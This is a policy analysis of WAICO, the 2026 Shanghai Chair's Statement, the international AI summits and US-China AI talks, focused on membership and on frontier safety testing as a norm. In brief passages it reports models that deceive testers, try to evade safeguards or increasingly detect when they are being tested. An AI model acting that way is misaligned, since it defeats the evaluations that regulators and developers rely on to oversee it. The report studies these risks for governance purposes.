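Much of what will determine WAICO's importance is not public. No budget, contribution scale or date for the first Council session has appeared. The powers of the Council's chair depend on rules of procedure that the Council has yet to adopt. The leadership was also undecided when SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The agreement itself is public, and SESEC's source list includes a copy on the Digital Watch website.

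### Who has joined?

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
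| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| All | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The names come from SESEC, which counts Russia as part of Asia. Guo didn't name the 38th member.

The published membership totals differ mainly because they come from different dates, so a July report of 29 members and a November report of 38 can both be right. The exception is MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, whose breakdown of six named countries, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries adds up to only 28 and leaves out Nicaragua.

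SESEC also reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Based on ordinary population figures, they have closer to 40% of the world's people, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

The list includes no member of the EU or of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the US, Britain, Japan and South Korea. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also absent, although they belong to BRICS. So are Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the opening, and Singapore, probably the Southeast Asian country with the most experience in governing AI. Kazakhstan is on the list although it also belongs to the American initiative Pax Silica. One of the absent countries may be the unnamed 38th member.

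Magliveras thinks the EU will never be interested, if only because it has its own AI Act. That reason isn't very strong, since a government with its own AI law can still join an organization that mostly arranges training and compares standards. Politics is a better explanation, but it doesn't fully determine who joins, because Serbia and Georgia are both official candidates for EU membership.

### The 2025 action plan

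The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a possible "international public good", in the translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its 13 points cover subjects such as data, energy, standards, safety tests and capacity building. WAICO's functions now include several of the same subjects, such as open source and technical standards, so it could take over parts of the plan. The shared platforms for safety tests would be the hardest part to take over, because the functions Magliveras lists don't include testing models.

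### The 2026 Chair's Statement

Most of the fifteen points in the Chair's Statement are typical of recent Chinese texts on AI. The passages on control, frontier models and agents in the version published by Jiemian are more notable.

Point 7 closely follows what Xi had said about safety that morning, including his demand for human control. It adds "tiered and category-based management", which usually means stricter rules for riskier systems. But it leaves out Xi's phrase "loss of control" and does not describe how people might lose control. It still has more on human control than the Shanghai Declaration, which has half a sentence on the subject.

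Point 8 treats frontier models mainly as a cybersecurity problem and warns of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It says "global leading AI enterprises" should do research "with prudence", give language models the necessary guardrails, deploy frontier models safely and guard against systemic risks.

The text addresses these companies directly, which is unusual for the conference, but the main American ones weren't there to answer. Its demands are also weak. It doesn't define "prudence" or the necessary guardrails, and it doesn't call for tests before release or a threshold at which a developer should stop. It also omits biological weapons and models that deceive their testers. The focus on cyberattacks may at least make agreement easier, since Graylin thinks China could accept proposals about stopping criminals and other bad actors.

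The wording on AI agents in point 9 is firmer. Agents "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries", and there must be ways to trace what they do and to raise an alarm. The statement uses "must" in only one other place, about training AI professionals. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a hospital would need a spending limit, a record of its orders and a warning when it tries something unusual. These requirements are sensible, and ordinary software can meet some of them. The statement doesn't specify who sets the limits, who reads the records or who pays when an agent exceeds its authority.

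Point 9 also calls for better "endogenous security capacity", which most likely means safety that developers build into the agent itself. Building this is much harder than setting a spending limit.

Point 10 contains the statement's most ambitious idea, crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale". The drafters mentioned it in connection with terrorists and organized crime, so it might not cover an accident at an AI company. They named no organization to run it, and emergency response isn't among the WAICO functions that Magliveras lists.

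Even the support for open source has conditions. Countries should encourage it "in a responsible manner" and "respect the independent choices of enterprises". That wording would allow Moonshot to publish its models and Alibaba to keep some of its closed, a choice that Chinese lab leaders described to Graylin as a business decision. It would also allow the export controls that China proposed three months later.

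Three Chinese government bodies also issued documents at the conference that cover some of the same subjects as the Chair's Statement. The National Development and Reform Commission's document is on AI capacity, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's is on ethics, and the Cyberspace Administration's is on agents. These documents probably matter more to companies in China than the Chair's Statement does, because the bodies that issued them can follow up with regulations.

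### What did Xi promise?

Xi promised to provide 5,000 training places over five years, extend the MAZU weather-warning system to 30 countries, and set up centers for applying AI with six groups of countries. Caixin Global lists the groups as ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and CELAC, which brings together Latin American and Caribbean states.

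China, rather than WAICO, made these promises, so it can keep them even if no other country ratifies the agreement. Guo gave no figures for any of the three in November, so progress is unclear, though four months is too short for a fair test. If training proceeds at an even pace, about 1,000 people should have received it by July 2027.

The MAZU promise will be the easiest to check, because a country's weather service either uses the system or doesn't. A training place could be a week of lectures or a master's degree. The centers are the vaguest promise, since a center could be a large laboratory or exist mostly in name. Some countries could also use more than one center. Ethiopia, for example, belongs to both the African Union and BRICS.

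The offers only partly match what the guests asked for. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted developing countries to have more access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Training people to use computing power doesn't give them access to it. The planned centers might provide some computing power, but Chinese developers are themselves short of the best chips.

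### Is WAICO a rival to the UN?

Chinese officials have presented WAICO from the start as an addition to the UN's work. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that in 2025 Beijing called it a "useful supplement" to the UN and other existing mechanisms. The agreement fits this description, because one of WAICO's functions is to bring global AI governance closer to the UN process. SESEC lists supporting the UN as one of WAICO's three work priorities, which includes helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact that UN members approved in 2024.

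The Global Fund for AI that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Graylin notes that this closely matches WAICO's plans for developing countries and sees a chance to connect the two.

Guterres's presence at the signing is weaker evidence than Chinese media suggest. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes his line about a seat at the table for every nation but omits his reminder that the UN has already built such a table.

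The first reason to see WAICO as a rival is that it sits outside the UN system, even though the UN had just opened a dialogue for all its members. In what Graylin calls the competitive view, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. This is plausible because the UN is slow. Magliveras points out that the UN's current AI initiatives can't produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

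Technical standards are the most likely source of conflict. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), lists harmonizing them first among WAICO's main functions. Six members of the RCC, an organization of mostly former Soviet states, had signed. If WAICO's members adopt a common standard, it will probably draw heavily on Chinese practice, and their suppliers will have to follow it whatever the UN later recommends. SESEC, which compares WAICO to China's Belt and Road infrastructure program, leaves open whether the organization will be truly pluralist or will in practice spread Chinese-led standards.

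Some of the evidence for rivalry is about China's rivalry with the United States. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese research institute's plainly competitive comparison of two paths for AI, an open one led by China through WAICO and an American one based on export controls and exclusive blocs. Three scholars who discussed the organization on a Tsinghua podcast, CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), likewise treated the question of whether it is a "geopolitical instrument" or a "public good" as one about American perceptions.

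WAICO could also become a caucus inside the UN. Its 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's 193, and one of its functions is to build consensus on policy. If they agreed on a position in Shanghai and defended it together in Geneva, WAICO would both complement the UN's work and increase China's influence over it. Magliveras mentions a similar prediction but thinks it is too early to judge. The members would first have to agree among themselves, and Brazil, Iran and Serbia want very different things from China.

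China now describes WAICO in terms less threatening to the UN. In 2025 Ma said the organization would start with guidelines. By 2026 capacity building came first in SESEC's list of priorities, and Guo emphasized it again in November. China may have found that training attracts more members than rules do. But the agreement still includes standards, so the Council can return to them whenever enough members want to.

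Graylin concludes that the competitive reading is right about China's intentions and that the complementary reading is right about the content of WAICO's work. This seems fair as a description of WAICO's plans, but there is no work to judge yet. Graylin recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO, for example as observers, instead of boycotting it. According to SESEC, the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state, so a European government could follow WAICO's discussions of standards without joining.

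## Does it set norms as the AI summits do?

So far, the Shanghai conference has not set norms as the AI summits have. Nobody has shown that a text from Shanghai changed how an AI company outside China behaves. The summits have done better, mostly because of one document from Seoul in May 2024, in which the leading US developers promised to test their models for severe risks and to publish how they would do it. Most of them did publish something. Since then, the summit texts have had more endorsers but less content, and the New Delhi declaration of 2026 never uses the word "safety".

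### How to recognize a norm

A norm is a shared expectation of how states or companies should act, whether or not it is law. Nobody can observe an expectation directly, but there are some useful tests:

- Who is in the room? A rule about frontier models means little if the companies that build them aren't there.
- Who endorses the text? A list of names lets others hold a government or company to what it accepted.
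- How specific is it? Someone should be able to tell when a signatory has broken it.
- Does anyone report afterwards on who kept their promises?
- Do laws or company rules change as a result?

The test about laws and company rules matters most, but it is the hardest to apply because a company might have made the same change anyway. A long list of endorsers is weak evidence by itself, because it is easy to get 80 governments to agree to a text that requires nothing of them.

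### What did the summits agree?

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, including the US, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named "issues of control" among the risks. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists them only as the "countries represented", which is not much firmer than the wording in Shanghai. But New Zealand formally joined almost a year later, which suggests the list is more than a record of attendance.

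A smaller group made the practical agreement on the second day, when leaders from ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They agreed that governments should make sure outsiders test frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists every participant, and China isn't among them. The governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests", which presumably excluded China.

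The same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration six months later (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They also started the network of AI safety institutes. Britain launched the first institute at Bletchley, and the leaders in Seoul called for a larger network. CnAISDA, which China presents as its counterpart, dates from 2025 and is not part of that group.

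*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes China as having refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration. That is a little unfair, since India and Brazil are not signatories either. A better comparison is the statement ministers agreed the next day. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that 27 countries and the EU supported it, again without China. The ministers wanted to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contains none.

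The companies' promises in Seoul were much more specific. Sixteen companies agreed to assess severe risks before they deploy a model, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text.

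Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. The organizers had approached others, which did not necessarily lack interest, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed just before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. This brought the total to 20.

China signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, while the US and Britain refused. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) listed 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, and Climate Action later counted 61 countries. The statement is mostly about access, sustainability and jobs. On safety, the signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and add nothing about testing.

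They also listed the 2025 World AI Conference as one of four "next AI milestones" at which they would follow up on their commitments. Some of the governments China wanted to reach had therefore already accepted the conference as a place for this kind of work. But no account of the 2025 conference describes anyone reporting there on what had happened since Paris.

India's summit in February 2026 was the first in the Global South. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. Other totals range from 88 to 91 countries and organizations, probably because some governments joined late. The US, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration.

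Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which suggests that it requires little of them. The drafters used "voluntary" ten times in about two pages, and wrote about "security" and "trustworthy" AI where the governments at Bletchley had written about safety. The signatories mostly "take note" of platforms and playbooks, including the Trusted AI Commons, which would let developers share tools and benchmarks. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

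After New Delhi, it no longer makes sense to call the summit series Western. Many of the governments that support China's organization also attend the summits. Of the 37 identified signatories of the WAICO agreement, 19, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Kenya, had endorsed the New Delhi text.

### What keeps going between summits?

The International AI Safety Report is the AI summits' most lasting result. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent report on the "state of the science", and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. The first full edition came out in January 2025. The 220-page *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026, with contributions from 100 experts, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

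The report makes no policy recommendations, which limits its direct effect but makes it easier for governments that disagree to use. Anonymous participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, this may be the summit series' clearest influence on China, and it didn't require China to sign anything.

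The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of it, and the Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organizing it, ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported. Switzerland wants to involve developing countries and to link rule-making more closely to science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Neither aim would by itself make frontier safety central to the summit again.

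### Both tracks side by side

| Meeting | Text | Endorsers | China's part | Most specific safety content | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Declaration | 28 countries, EU, later New Zealand | Endorsed | Research on frontier risks | International AI Safety Report |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safety testing statement | 10 countries, EU, leading developers | Not included | Outside tests before and after release | Safety institutes |
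| Seoul, 2024 | Company commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | 1 company, later 3 | Risk thresholds, no release above them | 12 published frameworks |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries, EU | Did not sign | Shared thresholds by early 2025 | None in the Paris text |
| Shanghai, 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | None listed | Host | A testing system, "encouraged" | None known |
| Paris, 2025 | Statement | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | Signed | Notes earlier commitments | New observatory on AI and energy |
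| Shanghai, 2025 | Action plan | None listed | Host | Shared platforms for safety tests | No body identified to carry it out |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Declaration | 87 countries, EU, one UN fund | Endorsed | Voluntary sharing of tools | Too early to tell |
| Shanghai, 2026 | Chair's Statement | None listed | Host | Limits and records for AI agents | Too early to tell |
| Shanghai, 2026 | WAICO agreement | 29 countries, later 38 | Host, first to ratify | Joint work on risks | One known ratification by November |

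China has endorsed the summits' broad declarations but none of the governments' texts on testing or thresholds. It is unclear how much of this was China's choice. The group that agreed on testing at Bletchley seems to have been invitation-only, but China attended the Seoul summit and could presumably have signed the ministers' statement.

Like the 2026 Shanghai statement, the Bletchley testing statement was a chair's statement that the host wrote and published, but the British host named the governments and companies that had agreed to it.

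### One norm followed through

Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities before release is a good norm to trace, because people discuss it at both the Shanghai conference and the AI summits. Testers try, for example, to get a model to help make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or evade its own safeguards. If they succeed, the developer can fix the model or hold it back.

On the summit side, the idea went from governments to companies within six months, although it did not start with the summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The Seoul summit persuaded other companies to write their own, and the deadline seems to have helped. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year, according to the *International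 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update between the two main editions. Some would probably have written one anyway, since customers and legislators were also pressing them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework by then. So 12 of the 17 companies from outside China had kept this promise. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, also lists France's Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as having no framework. It treats IBM and Samsung as borderline because both published something that wasn't really a framework for severe risks.

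Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, partly taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework earned only about a third of the possible points. The commitments were often too vague for the graders to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept them. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

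Outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own frameworks either. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for paying independent reviewers to check, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to doing so.

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the safety institute from the Bletchley summit, tests models before and after release. Its director, Adam Beaumont, told a panel in New Delhi that it also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that more independent evaluators can do this work, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). But the 2026 safety report warns that such tests are getting harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

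Some of this has become law. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how they can do this throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. Signing the code doesn't prove that a developer complies with the Act, but the code gives the EU's AI Office something to check signatories against. The Seoul summit probably helped make the published framework the standard format, but it didn't cause the AI Act, whose main terms European legislators had settled in December 2023.

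The link is clearer in California, where most of the leading US labs are based. Tanner and colleagues say the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a state law on frontier models, draw partly on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report that governments at Bletchley agreed to support.

The US federal government has not gone this far. President Trump's June 2026 order, which created the voluntary 30-day access to new models, doesn't mention testing and rules out any compulsory license. A separate federal center, CAISI, has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it is unclear whether CAISI will take part in the 30-day process.

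In Shanghai, the 2024 declaration encouraged countries to set up a testing system and the 2025 action plan proposed shared platforms for tests, but the 2026 Chair's Statement didn't ask for tests before release. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Chinese companies' own commitments, which include testing, closely mirror the ones from Seoul. The article also notes that DeepSeek, which had signed in 2024, was conspicuously absent when the companies renewed them at the 2025 conference.

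Chinese regulators can keep a company from opening a chatbot to the Chinese public until it satisfies them, a power the British institute lacks. So far they have used it mainly to control content. In the DigiChina collection, Lu describes China's requirements for foundation models as modest. Beijing would decide whether to add tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control, and it wouldn't need a conference to do so. If it added them, China could enforce this norm faster than most countries, at least for models it lets onto its own market.

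China also makes some of its proposals on AI testing outside Shanghai. Nine days before the 2026 conference opened, CAICT launched an international initiative on evaluating foundation models at a workshop of the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva, where it could expect more foreign engineers.

### Which is better placed to set norms?

The conference's best advantage is continuity. The same city and largely the same ministries organize it every year, so the people who wrote one text can improve it in the next. The summits' focus changes with each host, from "Safety" in Britain to "Action" in France and "Impact" in India, and earlier work gets lost. For example, ministers in Seoul promised shared thresholds, but the work lapsed because no permanent staff had the job of making sure France continued it.

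WAICO could increase this advantage because, unlike the summits, it will have a council that can vote and a secretariat that can collect reports. If its members adopted a common test for AI agents, the secretariat would at least have the job of asking whether they used it.

A forum for countries without frontier labs can also be useful for safety. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told the New Delhi panel that Singapore owns no aircraft technology but still has to care about how manufacturers build and maintain planes, because so many people pass through its airport. Most of Shanghai's guests are in the same position with AI. As buyers, they could insist on seeing safety tests before a government office or hospital uses a model. But Singapore hasn't joined WAICO, and most of the governments that have joined care more about getting AI than about testing it.

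The host's control of the text is a serious weakness. When the US and Britain refused to sign in Paris, they made their positions public. Guests in Shanghai can't do this, because nobody asks them to sign the declaration or the Chair's Statement. China gets a text without objections, but it can't later claim that Brazil or Thailand broke a promise. Governments did sign the WAICO agreement, but it contains rules for running an organization and hardly any for developing AI.

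The absence of the leading US labs is just as damaging for any norm on frontier models, because they build many of the models that most need testing. The Shanghai conference has no commitments from them and no way to get any. Schaefer, also in the DigiChina collection, calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and won't believe it is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joins.

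Seoul is evidence that the summits can set norms, since competing companies from several countries accepted the same written promises there, with a deadline. But the summits depended on unusually good conditions. The biggest labs had already written frameworks, governments were worried after ChatGPT, and the US administration of the time was friendly to the idea. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text added a similar safety promise. The eight companies that missed the deadline don't seem to have suffered for it, and non-profit organizations, not the summits, keep track of them.

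Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio, who speaks at both the AI summits and the Shanghai conference, told Transformer that he expected no treaties but that coordination "can be informal", and that such meetings help it along. This is probably true of the Shanghai conference too. By this standard it is fairly close to the summits, since both bring together people who otherwise rarely meet.

By the tests above, the summits have still done more to set norms than the conference has, because Seoul changed what companies publish and the safety report has influenced at least one law. Nearly all of that advantage dates from the first two summits. If Geneva produces another text like New Delhi's, the summits' advantage over the conference will rest almost entirely on older achievements.

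### Do the UN and the US–China talks matter more?

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership of these forums. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand participants from more than 170 countries, La Télé reported. Some in Tanner and colleagues' discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the debate abstract.

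The UN dialogue has its own 40-member scientific panel, chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel warned that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Like the summits' report, this one avoids policy recommendations.

The dialogue probably won't set norms soon. Its mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has three years. The US sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. A forum of 193 governments will find it even harder than the New Delhi summit did to agree on anything that constrains one of them. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the work of existing bodies, like an orchestra conductor. That could still be valuable for Shanghai, since other countries would find WAICO's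 standards easier to accept if they had gone through a UN process first.

The US–China talks involve only two governments, but according to the UN panel, the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. A testing rule that both enforced would therefore cover most frontier development, even if no other country agreed to it.

US-China talks on AI have moved quickly since May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to open a dialogue. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) said the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first round took place in September. Days later, around Xi's visit to Washington, both sides announced a channel for warning each other about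 AI incidents.

The two governments use different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue". The names differ less than they seem to, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. But someone who read only the American version could easily think that the two governments had set up talks about machines smarter than people.

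The bigger problem is that the announcements don't explain how the two sides would handle a warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. But as of mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The common scheme for reporting incidents that Graylin heard about in Shanghai in July could fill part of this gap, though there is no sign that the negotiators have taken it up.

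BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. No list of these guardrails has appeared. The two leaders still disagreed about global regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day. The US government seems willing to make a deal with China about particular dangers, but not to accept rules from an international body, whether in Shanghai, Geneva or New York.

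There are good reasons to expect little from US-China talks on AI safety. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated disputes. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects China not to negotiate in good faith on safety and wants to combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. That pressure could end the talks, since the controls are one of China's main complaints. The US tightened them again just before the Shenzhen meeting.

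McGuire may be too pessimistic about China's motives. Chinese regulators have begun to name loss of control as a risk in documents meant for their own industry, not for an American audience. But even sincere negotiators would have trouble checking whether the other side had tested a model, and neither government wants to show its best models to a rival.

The US–China talks now have more potential to set norms for frontier testing than the UN dialogue, the summits or the Shanghai conference, but they haven't yet produced a rule that developers could follow. Developers' legal obligations come from the EU, California and China's regulators. A bilateral deal would also leave out almost everyone who attends the Shanghai conference. If Washington and Beijing did agree on what counts as a serious incident, other governments would need somewhere to learn and adopt the definition, and WAICO and the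 UN would be obvious places.
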